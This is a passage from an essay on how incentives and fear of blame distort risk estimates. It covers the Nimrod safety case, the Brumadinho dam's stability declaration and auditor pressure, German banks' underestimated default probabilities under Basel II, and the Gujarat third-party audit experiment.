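Consultants, some of whom had never seen the aircraft, wrote long documents in obscure language, partly to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Few of the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod at its home base knew that a safety case existed. Auditors checked whether the authors had followed the process but seldom assessed the quality of the argument. The authors set out to show that the aircraft was safe, when they should have looked for reasons it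 might not be.

Several of these complaints had already come up in Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to chase paper trails. Pennington had found a similar problem in food safety when he led an inquiry into a 2005 E. coli outbreak in Wales that made 157 people ill and killed one. The butcher responsible had a hazard-control plan containing physically impossible claims about how fast his meat cooled, and the inspectors had not noticed.

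Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable, but he wanted the ministry to change them. He said they should be short, easy to understand and proportionate to the danger. The ministry should write them itself, with a major role for front-line crews and maintainers. Each aircraft type should have a single case, owned by the regulator and kept up to date throughout its service life.

He also wanted a new name, "Risk Cases", to make clear that the documents were for managing risk and did not assume safety. He defined a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP", meaning as low as reasonably practicable. The author of a risk case has to show what dangers remain and what people are doing about them, so a file with H73 still open would have been visibly incomplete.

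In a December 2009 statement, also headed *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. The four it rejected included his proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases". According to the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, the ministry argued that a new name would add confusion and that the intent could be achieved without one. The ministry may have been right, since a team convinced that its aircraft was safe could have filled in a risk case just as carelessly.

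The ministry followed him less closely than the total of 80 suggests. It accepted sixteen of the recommendations only "in principle", and implemented some of those differently. Military commanders, not the regulator, own the safety cases of aircraft in service, and manufacturers still supply the initial design safety case. When the panel reported in 2012, it had not examined in detail whether safety cases had become any shorter or more consistent. It marked many recommendations as complete because the new rules or posts existed. That is reasonable for a progress check, but it is little evidence of whether anyone's risk estimates had improved. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a later manual on air safety cases, keeps the old name "safety case" and uses the Nimrod case to teach common pitfalls.

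### Personal responsibility and the case against blame

Haddon-Cave's other main remedy was to make clear who was responsible for what. The ministry set up an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. It also appointed named officers at several levels of command, called "duty holders", who answer for risk to life. Each receives a letter setting out their authority. Haddon-Cave wanted these letters to make plain that officers who delegate a task remain responsible for it. Engineers in airworthiness posts gained a direct line to the regulator, outside the normal chain of command.

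He also criticized ten people individually: three managers at BAE, three members of the project team, two QinetiQ employees, and two former heads of defense logistics. Blackburn noted in *A report that must inaugurate reform* that it was unusual to identify culpable individuals. Haddon-Cave defended the decision, saying that he had named people only where it was "necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest" (quoted in SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*). In December 2009 the Defence Secretary told Parliament that RAF police were investigating, as Irwin Mitchell's *New Air Safety Body To Be Launched* reports.

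BAE first responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", while QinetiQ said that it needed time to digest the findings and would seek to learn from them. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash [includes company responses]* includes both responses. In another statement, apparently also from BAE, the company accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures and apologized unreservedly (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*). Baber told the inquest that the central problem was a "fundamental design flaw". This was true, but the flaw predated everyone who worked on the safety case.

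Others disputed how Haddon-Cave had distributed the blame. The unsigned website *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* argues that the ministry had been running down its airworthiness system since the late 1980s, and that he ignored evidence of this when he dated the decline from 1998. If this is right, some of the responsibility belongs to earlier officials whom he did not name. The coroner had accused the ministry of a "cavalier approach to safety". Haddon-Cave thought this unjustified, because he saw the main problems as structure, culture and procedure rather than indifference.

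Many safety specialists favour less blame, because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes. Haddon-Cave partly agreed. He recommended a "just culture", in which staff can report honest errors without punishment but still answer for reckless conduct. But the Nimrod safety case does not support removing blame altogether. Its reviewers had too little reason to read what they signed, and promising them leniency would not have given them one.

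Blaming officers for skipping steps they control gives them much less reason to distort the risk estimate than blaming them for accidents does. An officer cannot guarantee that an aircraft will never catch fire, and one who expects punishment whenever it does has a motive to hide the risk. Any officer can read a report and ask about its open hazards, and can prove having done both whether or not an accident follows. Officers may still treat these steps as a formality, as Patil and colleagues warned about process accountability in general, so a superior has to ask about the substance of the hazards as well as whether somebody read the file.

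It is harder to establish whether the new system achieved this, since a few years without a fatal accident would prove little. Aerossurance mentions that speakers at an engineering seminar in 2017 discussed "the use of safety reporting to intimidate management". This is only one remark from one event, but it suggests that clear responsibility may have a drawback. Once a named manager has received a report, that manager can no longer claim ignorance, so a subordinate can use the report to threaten as well as to warn.

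The ministry rejected Haddon-Cave's proposal to put the officials who release aircraft into service inside the new regulator, and left the decision to release aircraft with the assistant chiefs of the armed services. Blackburn objected in *Ministers should always be ultimately accountable* that ministers would apparently not be directly accountable if another aircraft were lost.

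## The stability declaration for the Brumadinho dam

The people who signed the Nimrod's safety case had barely looked at the hazard that mattered, but engineers at an iron ore mine in southeastern Brazil studied theirs closely. They calculated a waste dam's margin of safety against failure and found it was below the accepted minimum. An outside auditor still declared the dam stable. US regulators allege that the auditor's report used a lower minimum.

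The dam belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers, and held tailings, the crushed and often wet waste left after a mine extracts its ore. *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019), which Vale commissioned, says the dam collapsed at about 12:28 p.m. on January 25, 2019. About 9.7 million cubic meters of waste poured down the valley near the town of Brumadinho and destroyed a canteen where mine workers were having lunch. The collapse killed 270 people. Vale had added no tailings to the dam since 2016.

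### Strength divided by load

A dam of this type has no separate wall, so the solid waste has to hold itself in place. The main danger is liquefaction, in which loose, wet material suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. Engineers express the margin against a collapse as a safety factor:

safety factor = strength / load

The load is the stress that the dam's weight puts on the surface along which it would slide, and the strength is the most stress that the material there can resist. The slope fails when the ratio of strength to load falls below 1. The minimum ratio at issue for Brumadinho was 1.3, which means the strength must exceed the load by at least 30%. A dam at 1.3 can lose 23% of its strength before it slides, while one at 1.06 can lose less than 6%.

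The margin exists because nobody can inspect the whole inside of a dam. Engineers estimate its strength from samples and instruments, and the material may weaken later. Suppose the errors in calculated safety factors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (typical error) of 0.1, an invented figure. The chance that the true factor is below 1 is then about 1 in 740 if the calculated factor is 1.3, and about 31% if it is 1.05. A dam that is still standing must have a true factor above 1 under current conditions, so these probabilities apply to conditions it has yet to meet, such as a sudden shock or a very wet season.

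Brazilian rules required both an outside auditor and the dam's owner to sign a stability declaration, which was an attestation but also served as a sign-off. Knauth (2026) reports in *Unfall* that survivors and relatives suing in Germany argue that if the auditor had refused to sign, the authorities would have evacuated nearby communities and people would not have gone into the mine.

### From 1.3 to 1.05

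In April 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Vale in a federal court in New York. The SEC (2022) alleged that Vale had manipulated dam audits since 2016 and obtained fraudulent stability certificates, while assuring investors that all its dams were certified stable. Vale denied this and said it would defend itself (Insurance Journal, *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims*, 2022). The figures that follow come from the SEC's complaint, and no court has ruled on them.

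According to the complaint, an engineering firm calculated a safety factor of 1.06 for the dam. The firm would not revise its analysis, and Vale removed the firm from the work. A reinterpretation then produced a factor of 1.09, still far below the minimum of 1.3. The auditor's report replaced that minimum with 1.05, so the dam passed. After the auditor agreed to sign the declaration, Vale awarded the auditor a contract worth more than $2.1 million.

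The SEC did not name the auditor, but Brazilian prosecutors and the press did. The Brazilian Report identifies it as TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company that certified the dam four months before the collapse.

If the allegations are right, lowering the minimum was enough for the dam to pass, and the reinterpretation did not change the result. Both 1.06 and 1.09 fail a minimum of 1.3 and pass a minimum of 1.05. The report still showed the dam's calculated strength. A specialist who read it could have noticed the unusual minimum, but someone who saw only the declaration would have learned that the dam had passed.

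A lower minimum can be reasonable if the engineer deliberately used pessimistic figures for strength, because the calculation then already includes some of the margin. But the engineer has to make that argument before seeing the result, or at least without relying on it. The figures also have to be pessimistic, and the SEC alleged the opposite. NYU Law's *Final Judgment as to Defendant Vales S.A* (2023), an entry in a database of enforcement cases, quotes the SEC's claims that Vale knowingly used unreliable laboratory data and concealed important information from its safety auditors. If so, even 1.06 may have overstated the dam's stability.

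In March 2019, TÜV SÜD wrote to Vale that it could not confirm the stability of nine other dams because "optimistic choices of parameters" had gone into its calculations, according to the BBC's *Brazil dam* (2019). The letter is not direct evidence about the dam that collapsed, but it makes it harder to believe that the company usually erred on the side of caution. However, TÜV SÜD was under investigation by then, which gave it a strong reason not to confirm the stability of any dam.

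### The chance of a rupture

A draft of a separate analysis, on the probability that the dam would rupture, still used 1.3 as the standard for the safety factor. If engineers had come to believe that 1.05 was enough for this dam, the draft should have used that figure too. The lower figure appeared instead in the report on which the declaration depended. There may be an innocent explanation, since people revise drafts and the two documents had different purposes. But the difference fits the SEC's account that the need for a signature drove the change.

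Prosecutors in the state of Minas Gerais also said that what Vale recorded internally differed from what it told others. *Vale–Tüv Süd collusion said to have caused tragedy in Brumadinho* (Rodrigues, 2020) reports that the prosecutors said they had found an internal list of ten dams "in unacceptable security conditions", including the one that collapsed.

The probability analysis had a serious flaw of its own. The draft's authors set the chance of liquefaction equal to the chance of a trigger, meaning a sudden event that disturbs the dam, and put it at 1 in 1,000 a year. A full calculation would have two parts:

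P(liquefaction) = P(trigger) × P(liquefaction if there is a trigger) + P(no trigger) × P(liquefaction if there is no trigger)

The draft's shortcut in effect sets the second probability in this formula to 1, which cautiously assumes that every trigger brings the dam down. It also sets the last probability to zero, which assumes that the dam can never liquefy without a trigger. The cautious assumption is easy to see, so the whole estimate can look more conservative than it is.

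The expert panel concluded that the dam had failed in the way that the shortcut left out. The Chemical Engineer's *Several factors led to fatal Brazil dam collapse, reports expert panel* says the dam was only "marginally stable", with high stresses inside the downstream slope. Under that constant load the waste slowly deformed, a process called creep. Heavy rain in late 2018 then weakened the material above the water level. The small amount of water between damp grains holds them together by suction, as in damp sand, and soaking the grains removes that suction. Schandert (2019), in *Brumadinho*, reports that the panel blamed the combination of creep and lost suction. Neither is the kind of sudden event counted in the draft.

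If creep and rain alone gave the dam a 1 in 50 chance of liquefying in a given year (an invented figure), the total risk would be about 1 in 48, roughly twenty times the draft's estimate. The shortcut also ignores how weak the dam is. It would give the same probability to a dam with a safety factor of 1.06 and one with a factor of 1.25 if they faced the same triggers, although creep and rain are much more dangerous to the weaker dam.

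The collapse alone does not show that the estimated annual risk of 1 in 1,000 was wrong, since a dam with that risk has about a 4% chance of collapsing within forty years. The way the dam collapsed is better evidence, but specialists still dispute how it happened. Brazil's Federal Police concluded that drilling into the dam triggered the collapse. If they are right, the doubtful step is the claim that triggers would occur only once in a thousand years, since people were drilling into the dam.

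Nothing in this error suggests self-protection. Engineers often think of liquefaction as set off by a shock, so an honest analyst could have made the same simplification. The change to the threshold is harder to explain as an honest mistake.

### A certificate with conditions

According to the BBC, investigators established that TÜV SÜD's staff had "solved" the problem of the failed analysis by attaching conditions to their approval. For example, the certificate depended on no explosions taking place around the site, which the BBC called unlikely in mining country.

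TÜV SÜD (2019) defended the declaration on the same grounds, saying it described the dam's condition when Vale received the document. In the accompanying report, which it called very comprehensive, the company had told Vale to avoid drilling, heavy machinery and detonations, among other things. The company added that witnesses at a Brazilian Senate inquiry had mentioned detonations near the dam on the day it collapsed.

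An estimate that assumes the owner obeys such conditions can be far lower than the actual risk to the people living below the dam. Suppose the annual chance of a collapse is 1 in 10,000 if the owner keeps to the conditions and 1 in 100 if not, and that the two cases are equally likely. The actual risk is then about 1 in 200, fifty times the estimate that assumes the owner complies. The auditor could truthfully report the lower figure, and if the owner set off an explosion and the dam gave way, the owner would be responsible.

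Conditional approval is still common and often sensible. A weight limit makes a bridge safer if drivers can obey it and somebody enforces it. A ban on detonations near a working mine is much harder to keep. If the auditor could not check whether Vale complied, the condition did more to determine who would be held responsible for a collapse than to prevent one.

If the expert panel is right about the cause, the conditions also addressed the wrong danger, because they restricted work such as blasting, and the owner could not control the rain. Closer monitoring might not have helped either, as the panel found "no apparent signs of distress prior to failure". Claims Journal's *Vale Report Blames Water Level for Brazil Mining Waste Dam Disaster* (2019) contrasts this finding with the view that there were ample warnings. If the police are right, the ban on drilling was the precaution the dam needed,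 and TÜV SÜD has a stronger defense.

Vale told the BBC that regular internal and external audits had found no anomaly that implied an imminent risk of rupture. The owner could therefore rely on the auditor's signature, while the auditor could rely on conditions that only the owner could meet. The declaration gave both of them a defense against liability. On the Nimrod, each organization had been reassured by the others' approval without noticing the gap between them, whereas at Brumadinho the gap was written into the declaration's conditions.

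### Firms that would not sign

Two other companies had refused to approve the dam, and Vale dismissed them, according to the BBC. Prosecutors said Vale systematically used "retaliation and reward" against audit firms. They said firms that disagreed with Vale's goals lost access to contracts, while TÜV SÜD gave in to pressure. The SEC's similar allegation is not wholly independent support, because the SEC thanked the same state prosecutors for helping with its investigation.

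Replacing firms that refuse to approve a dam can make a wrong approval more likely, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each firm has a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe dam, independently of the others. If the owner asks up to three firms and stops when one approves, the chance of a wrong approval rises to 49% (1 − 0.8³). The public sees one signed declaration whether the owner asked one firm or three. A rule that made owners disclose every refusal would at least let a regulator tell the difference.

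When a firm is dismissed, the remaining firms also learn that they could lose work by refusing to certify a dam. TÜV SÜD entered Brazilian mining by buying a São Paulo engineering consultancy in 2013, and had contracts worth €4 million with Vale at and around the site. Under one, signed in December 2017, it was paid to assess liquefaction and suggest solutions at the same dam it was certifying. The BBC reported some evidence that its inspectors worried about losing contracts if they did not certify the dam. Vale both chose and paid the auditor, an arrangement known as auditee-pays, which researchers have tried to reform in a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

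### Money or fear of blame?

Investigators seized internal emails in which TÜV SÜD's Brazilian staff raised concerns about the dam in 2018. On May 13, one of them wrote that the liquefaction studies were nearly finished, "but everything points that it won't pass". Two days later, staff warned that the results "leave us in a very vulnerable position". On November 9, after the company had certified the dam, an employee wrote that it "has a liquefaction problem".

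These emails are better evidence of a private estimate than anything in the Challenger or Nimrod records, where most people seem to have believed what they signed. They do not show why the staff signed, since "vulnerable" could refer to a lawsuit, the contracts with Vale, or both.

Money explains the decision to sign more easily than fear of blame does. An auditor who cared only about avoiding blame would have refused, as two firms apparently did, because signing for a dam that had failed the usual test risked more blame if it collapsed. Fear of blame is a better explanation for the form of the approval. The report stated its own minimum and listed forbidden activities, which the auditors could point to after a collapse.

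After the collapse, a false assurance became far more dangerous to TÜV SÜD than a lost contract. Two days later, employees discussed three other dams they had certified. One told his boss not to worry because the collapse had affected all three, which the BBC took to mean that nobody could now check the work. By March the company was refusing to vouch for nine dams, though the dams had probably not changed much in a few weeks.

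### The proceedings

Vale settled the SEC's case in March 2023 for $55.9 million, made up of a $25 million penalty, $25 million in disgorgement (the surrender of improper gains) and $5.9 million in interest. The payment was about 1.4% of the more than $4 billion that, by the SEC's account, Vale lost in market value after the collapse. The court entered its final judgment on April 11, and Vale neither admitted nor denied the allegations covered by the settlement. The SEC (2023) said the settlement would permanently bar Vale from violating two US securities laws. According to a company statement in Jaeger's *SEC*, the SEC would not oppose Vale's motion to dismiss the claims that the company had acted with fraudulent or reckless intent. The settlement therefore leaves open whether anyone moved the threshold dishonestly.

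The case also concerned harm to investors, who relied on what Vale published about its dams. Responsibility for the deaths is a matter for courts in Brazil and Germany.

In January 2020 Brazilian prosecutors charged 16 people with aggravated murder and environmental crimes. Eleven had worked for Vale, including its former chief executive Fábio Schvartsman, and five for TÜV SÜD. They face 12 to 30 years in prison for homicide alone. The prosecutors also charged both companies with environmental crimes. Vale said it was perplexed by the accusations of fraud and that it was too early to say anyone had deliberately accepted the risk of a collapse. TÜV SÜD repeated that it wanted the facts to come out.

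The criminal trial began in February 2026, seven years after the collapse. In early June the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, one of Brazil's highest courts, reopened the criminal cases against Schvartsman. *Brumadinho* (Costa, 2026) reported that the same judges were then due to hear appeals from one Vale engineer and three from TÜV SÜD, who wanted the court to end the proceedings against them.

In Munich, about 1,500 survivors, relatives and others affected are demanding more than €600 million from TÜV SÜD in a civil trial that resumed on December 2, 2026. The judges must decide whether the German parent company bears responsibility for events in Brazil. According to *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter*, by the news agency KNA (2026), the court still lacked the technical reports it had ordered in late November. TÜV SÜD has always maintained that the declarations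 complied with Brazilian law at the time. They could have complied even if a minimum safety factor of 1.05 was reckless engineering.

Munich prosecutors have been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager on suspicion of negligent homicide since 2019 but have brought no charge. The time limit for prosecution expires in January 2029, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* (2026) by the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), which supported the criminal complaint behind the investigation.

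The threat of punishment has made it harder to find out what happened. In 2019 a Brazilian prosecutor complained that TÜV SÜD was choosing to stay silent. Áurea Carolina, a member of Congress, told the BBC it was natural for people accused of a crime not to want to explain everything, though she thought a disaster of this size called for more. The Munich court is now questioning two Brazilian engineers and a German one as witnesses. The claimants' lawyer, Jan Erik Spangenberg, says Brazilian employees had doubts and showed the German engineer a presentation, and that the decision to certify the dam came immediately afterwards. The first witness, one of the Brazilians, said staff saw the German engineer as a kind of superior. The witness also told the court that he faces criminal proceedings in Brazil, which gives him a reason to attribute the decision to someone senior to him.

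## German banks' default estimates under model-based regulation

The auditors at Brumadinho had a financial motive and also feared blame, and we cannot tell from one collapse how much either affected their figures. The effect of a financial motive is easier to measure in bank lending. Since 2007, large German banks have estimated the risk of their own loans and held less capital when the estimates were low. Enough borrowers default each year for researchers to compare the estimates with what happened, which is impossible for events as rare as a catastrophe caused by AI. The banks' staff also had little reason to fear blame for any one default, so the case shows roughly how much a financial motive can affect estimates on its own.

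### Why a lower estimate saved money

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders instead of depositors or other lenders, and it absorbs losses first. Governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue failing banks, which encourages banks to take more risk with less capital than is good for the public. Regulators therefore set a minimum level of capital. Under Basel I, a 1988 international agreement, a bank needed €8 million of capital for every €100 million of ordinary company loans, however likely the borrowers were to default. Critics objected that this rewarded banks for making riskier loans, which paid more interest but needed no extra capital.

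Basel II, which took effect in 2007, let banks either keep the flat rule or use a formula that set the capital requirement from their own estimate of each firm's probability of default (PD) within the next year. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, calculate that a PD of 0.38%, the median in their data, required €5.19 million of capital for every €100 million of unsecured lending, while a PD of 0.54% required €6.09 million. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so lowering a PD saves the most capital when the PD is already very low. For the quarter of loans with the lowest PDs, the requirement was about €1.9 million per €100 million, and at that rate €8 million of capital supports about €420 million of lending.

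The models were expensive to build and run, and many banks had more than a hundred of them. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the study adopted the new approach, but they made about half of the loans.

### Comparing the estimates with defaults

Supervisors had to approve each model before it could affect a bank's capital requirement. The bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years, and once it moved a portfolio of loans to the new rules, it could not move it back. The process took up to five years. In the meantime, a bank had some loans under the new rules and others under the old ones. It reported probabilities of default (PDs) for both, but only the PDs for loans under the new rules affected its capital requirement.

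Behn and colleagues used this overlap. Their data came from the credit register of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and covered loans of at least €1.5 million. The averages for the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012 were:

| | Reported PD | Actual default rate | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans under the new rules | 1.76% | 2.59% | 8.8% |
| Loans under the old rules | 2.62% | 2.17% | 7.9% |

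Across 237,985 yearly observations of loans under the new rules, the reported PDs implied about 4,190 defaults, but about 6,160 occurred. The reported PDs were below the actual default rate by 1.5 percentage points in 2008 and by between 0.3 and 1.0 points in each later year. Behn and colleagues had estimated the gap at 0.5 to 1 percentage points in an earlier working paper, also called *The limits of model-based regulation*.

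The banks' default estimates stayed too low through the recovery from Germany's 2008 and 2009 recession, and the same banks did not underestimate defaults on their other loans. The recession alone therefore does not seem to explain the low estimates, although models that learn from past defaults are usually too optimistic in a recession.

Firms that borrow from several banks allow a closer comparison. A German firm that defaults on one loan normally counts as in default on all of them, so all its lenders are estimating the probability of the same event. Behn and colleagues compared estimates for firms that had loans under both sets of rules in the same year, and found that the probability of default (PD) was 22% to 29% lower where it affected capital requirements. If a bank whose capital requirement didn't depend on the PD put a firm at 1%, a bank whose requirement did would typically put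 it at 0.71% to 0.78%.

The PDs under the old rules are an imperfect benchmark. They were too high on average, and the banks had a reason to look careful because they wanted their supervisors' approval. Some of the 22% to 29% difference may therefore reflect extra caution at one bank rather than understatement at the other. The shortfall against actual defaults does not depend on this comparison.

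### Where the gain was larger

In the journal version, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) report that banks with more to gain underreported more. Banks with little capital to spare gave lower PDs than better-capitalized banks for the same firm in the same year. This result is stronger because arithmetic alone would have produced the opposite pattern. The capital ratio divides capital by risk-weighted loans, so a low PD raises it. Banks that depended more on lending for their income also gave lower PDs. Size was an exception, as the larger banks among the 45 gave somewhat higher PDs for the same firm.

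The discrepancy was greatest for the loans that looked safest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest PDs, the average PD was 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. That is roughly 315 defaults, compared with the 36 implied by the banks' figures. In the riskiest quarter, defaults were only 1.2 times the reported level. Sorting loans by PD exaggerates this contrast, because loans whose risk was underestimated by accident also end up in the lowest group. The comparisons within the same firm are less affected by this problem, and they also show larger gaps for safer firms. A lower PD saved the most capital on the safest-looking loans, but errors there were also harder to notice because defaults were rarest. The study cannot separate these two effects. If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of their loans,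 an increase of 76%. The safest-looking quarter accounts for €24.4 billion of that.

Fear of blame is a poor explanation for this. A low estimated probability of default (PD) did not protect anyone from blame when the borrower defaulted, and if anything made the lender look careless. Fear of the supervisor probably limited the distortion. When a portfolio moved to the new rules, the PDs on its existing loans did not change significantly, and the supervisor could easily have spotted a sudden drop. The extra understatement was in new loans, where PDs fell short of actual default rates by 0.8 to 1 percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before. Loans under the old rules showed no such change.

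Behn and colleagues suggest that staff had less reason to enter unfavorable "soft" information, such as doubts about a firm's managers, into the models. They do not accuse the banks of fraud.

### Interest rates as evidence of private beliefs

A bank that gives its supervisor too low a PD saves capital as long as nobody notices. A bank that believes the same low PD when it sets its prices loses money. The interest rate on a loan may therefore be better evidence of what the lender thinks than the figure in the report. Roughly,

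interest rate = cost of funds and administration + (PD × share of the loan lost in a default) + profit margin

If two loans differ only in the lender's view of the risk, the lender who expects more defaults charges the higher rate.

Behn and colleagues found that banks charged higher interest rates on the loans with lower estimated probabilities of default (PDs). For the same firm in the same year, the interest rate was 1 to 2 percentage points higher on loans under the new rules. They infer that the banks knew about the risk and left it out of the PDs they reported.

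The size of the difference weakens this inference. Under Basel II's standard assumption, a lender loses 45% of an unsecured loan in a default. The average shortfall in the PDs was 0.83 percentage points, so covering it would take an interest rate only about 0.4 points higher. The measured difference is several times that, so something else must account for most of it and could account for all of it. A bank may charge more because its loan runs longer or the customer cannot borrow elsewhere. Behn and colleagues controlled for loan size, collateral and whether the bank was the firm's main lender, but not for everything that affects an interest rate.

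The register also contains no interest rates. Behn and colleagues inferred them from repayment patterns and firms' total interest payments, which left only 1,677 observations for the within-firm comparison of rates, against 50,798 for probabilities of default (PDs). Even an accurate interest rate would reflect the view of whoever set it, who may never have spoken to the people running the risk model. The inferred rates are suggestive, but the link between low PDs and scarce capital is better evidence of a financial motive.

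US data show a similar pattern. In *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, Plosser and Santos studied syndicates, groups of banks that share a single loan, and found that members with less capital reported lower risk. These banks' estimates also explained loan prices less well. An earlier version, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, found that banks' estimates of a whole portfolio's probability of default differed by up to one percentage point.

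### Explanations that need no dishonesty

Competition between honest banks could produce some of the same results. If three banks assess a firm whose true PD is 2% and in good faith arrive at 1%, 2% and 3%, the bank at 1% can offer the cheapest loan, so it wins the business and its figure enters the register. Economists call this a winner's curse, and it fits the finding that the extra understatement was in new loans. It does not fit the higher interest rates, since an overoptimistic bank should win by charging less, and it does not obviously explain why banks short of capital gave lower PDs. But the interest rates are weak evidence, so honest optimism may well explain part of the shortfall.

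Another explanation may be that the rules were too rigid. Banks needed permission to change an approved model, and frequent manual corrections attracted attention, whereas they could change their prices at any time. If rigidity were the cause, banks with more discretion should have done better. Some banks had more discretion because they estimated their losses after a default as well as the PD, but their loans had lower capital requirements and higher losses. This is evidence against rigidity as the cause, although most of the differences were not statistically significant once Behn and colleagues added their full set of controls.

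### Why approval did not prevent it

Supervisors tested the models on data from a period when a low default estimate did not reduce a bank's capital requirement. Approval changed the incentives of the people supplying the inputs, so a model could pass an honest test and perform worse afterwards. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For the same reason, they doubt that models written by supervisors would have solved the problem.

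Supervisors also examined one model at a time, which made a modest bias hard to prove. The usual check, which Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026) explain in *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data*, a staff paper of the European Banking Authority, rejects a PD if the default rate among n borrowers reaches

PD + 1.645 × √(PD × (1 − PD) / n)

The second term allows for bad luck, so that a correct PD fails only 5% of the time. For a PD of 0.83%, the limit is 1.5% with 500 borrowers and 0.9% with 50,000. A bank with 500 borrowers could have 1.5 times the predicted defaults and still pass. Defaults also cluster in bad years, so the limit should be higher. With 200 borrowers and a PD of 5%, the limit is 15 defaults if they are independent, but 27 if they are strongly linked to each other and persist from year to year.

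Leniency may also have mattered. Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, studied what happened when the European Central Bank took over supervision of large euro area banks in 2014. For loans to the same firm, German supervisors had previously accepted risk weights (the percentages that determine capital) about 8 points lower from larger banks than from smaller ones, although the larger banks lost more on those loans. After the change, the larger banks' risk weights rose by about 7 points relative to the smaller banks', and their PDs by 4.1%.

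The stricter supervisor removed the bias but also made the large banks' models worse at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not, at least among safer loans. Their estimated probabilities of default moved closer together. A bank that gave every borrower the average default rate would be perfectly calibrated, but its estimates would not help it decide whom to lend to.

### Supervision and estimates since 2014

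The ECB later reviewed banks' internal models on site and reported more than 5,000 findings for banks to correct (ECB, 2021). According to the ECB, its measures raised risk-weighted assets under the models it investigated by €275 billion, or 12%. When inspectors find a serious underestimate, they can order a bank to multiply its PDs by a set factor until it repairs the model. Beyer and Kund, in *Severity over quantity. Drivers of supervisory capital add-ons in internal ratings-based models*, counted 267 inspections between 2014 and 2020 that ended in such add-ons. The size of the add-on depended on the few most severe failings, mostly in how banks handled their data. Poor data can result from carelessness, so the add-ons do not show how much of the underestimation was deliberate.

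The add-ons made banks hold tens of billions of euros in extra capital, while the ECB's fines over the same years came to €44.3 million. An add-on ends the saving from a low PD but does not take back what the bank has already saved. If inspectors catch half of the low estimates and only correct them, estimating low still saves banks money on average. The final Basel III rules, agreed in 2017, reduce this reward directly by setting minimum PDs and limiting how far a bank's own models can push its capital requirement below the standard one. Once a bank reaches that limit, lowering its estimates further saves it nothing.

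More recent figures look very different from those of 2008 to 2012. Casellina and colleagues examined loans to small and medium-sized businesses by 45 EU banks from 2017 to 2024 and found the average PD was 1.5 times the default rate. They attribute a decline in underestimated loans to better data and wider safety margins. The period studied may explain some of the gap between the PD and the default rate, because a PD is meant to be a long-run average and governments protected many borrowers during the pandemic. The loans and countries also differ from those in the German study, so the difference between the two studies does not measure the effect of the reforms.

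The average also doesn't show that some banks still estimate too low. Under the standard check, PDs were too low for 16.7% of lending, but that check is too strict because it treats defaults as independent. Allowing for correlation between defaults reduces the share to about 3%. One unnamed bank failed the standard check on more than half of its lending in every year from 2018 to 2024.

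## The Gujarat experiment on who picks and pays the auditor

The German banks assessed their own loans. Many regulators instead rely on an outside auditor, but the audited company usually picks and pays that auditor, as Vale did at Brumadinho. To measure how much this arrangement distorts auditors' reports, researchers need to compare these reports with those by auditors someone else chose. Economists came close to making that comparison for factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

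*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with Gujarat's pollution regulator at 473 industrial plants. About half of the plants kept hiring their own auditors. The others had to use auditors whom the researchers assigned at random.

### The market before the reform

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the regulator. To guard against conflicts of interest, the court barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

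But hardly anyone checked the reports, so auditors had little reason to fear that penalty. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the experiment, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At such prices many auditors cannot have taken all the required measurements. Even before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the system produced unreliable information.

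### The new rules

The experiment covered the 2009 and 2010 audits of plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones as a control group. A plant under the new rules could not choose or dismiss its auditor. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of research money, enough to cover a full audit and leave a modest profit.

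Staff from independent engineering colleges also repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, using the same methods, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew that these back-checks took place but not when or where. If each visit had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who invented readings on ten visits would have an 89% chance of at least one back-check on those visits (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

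In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

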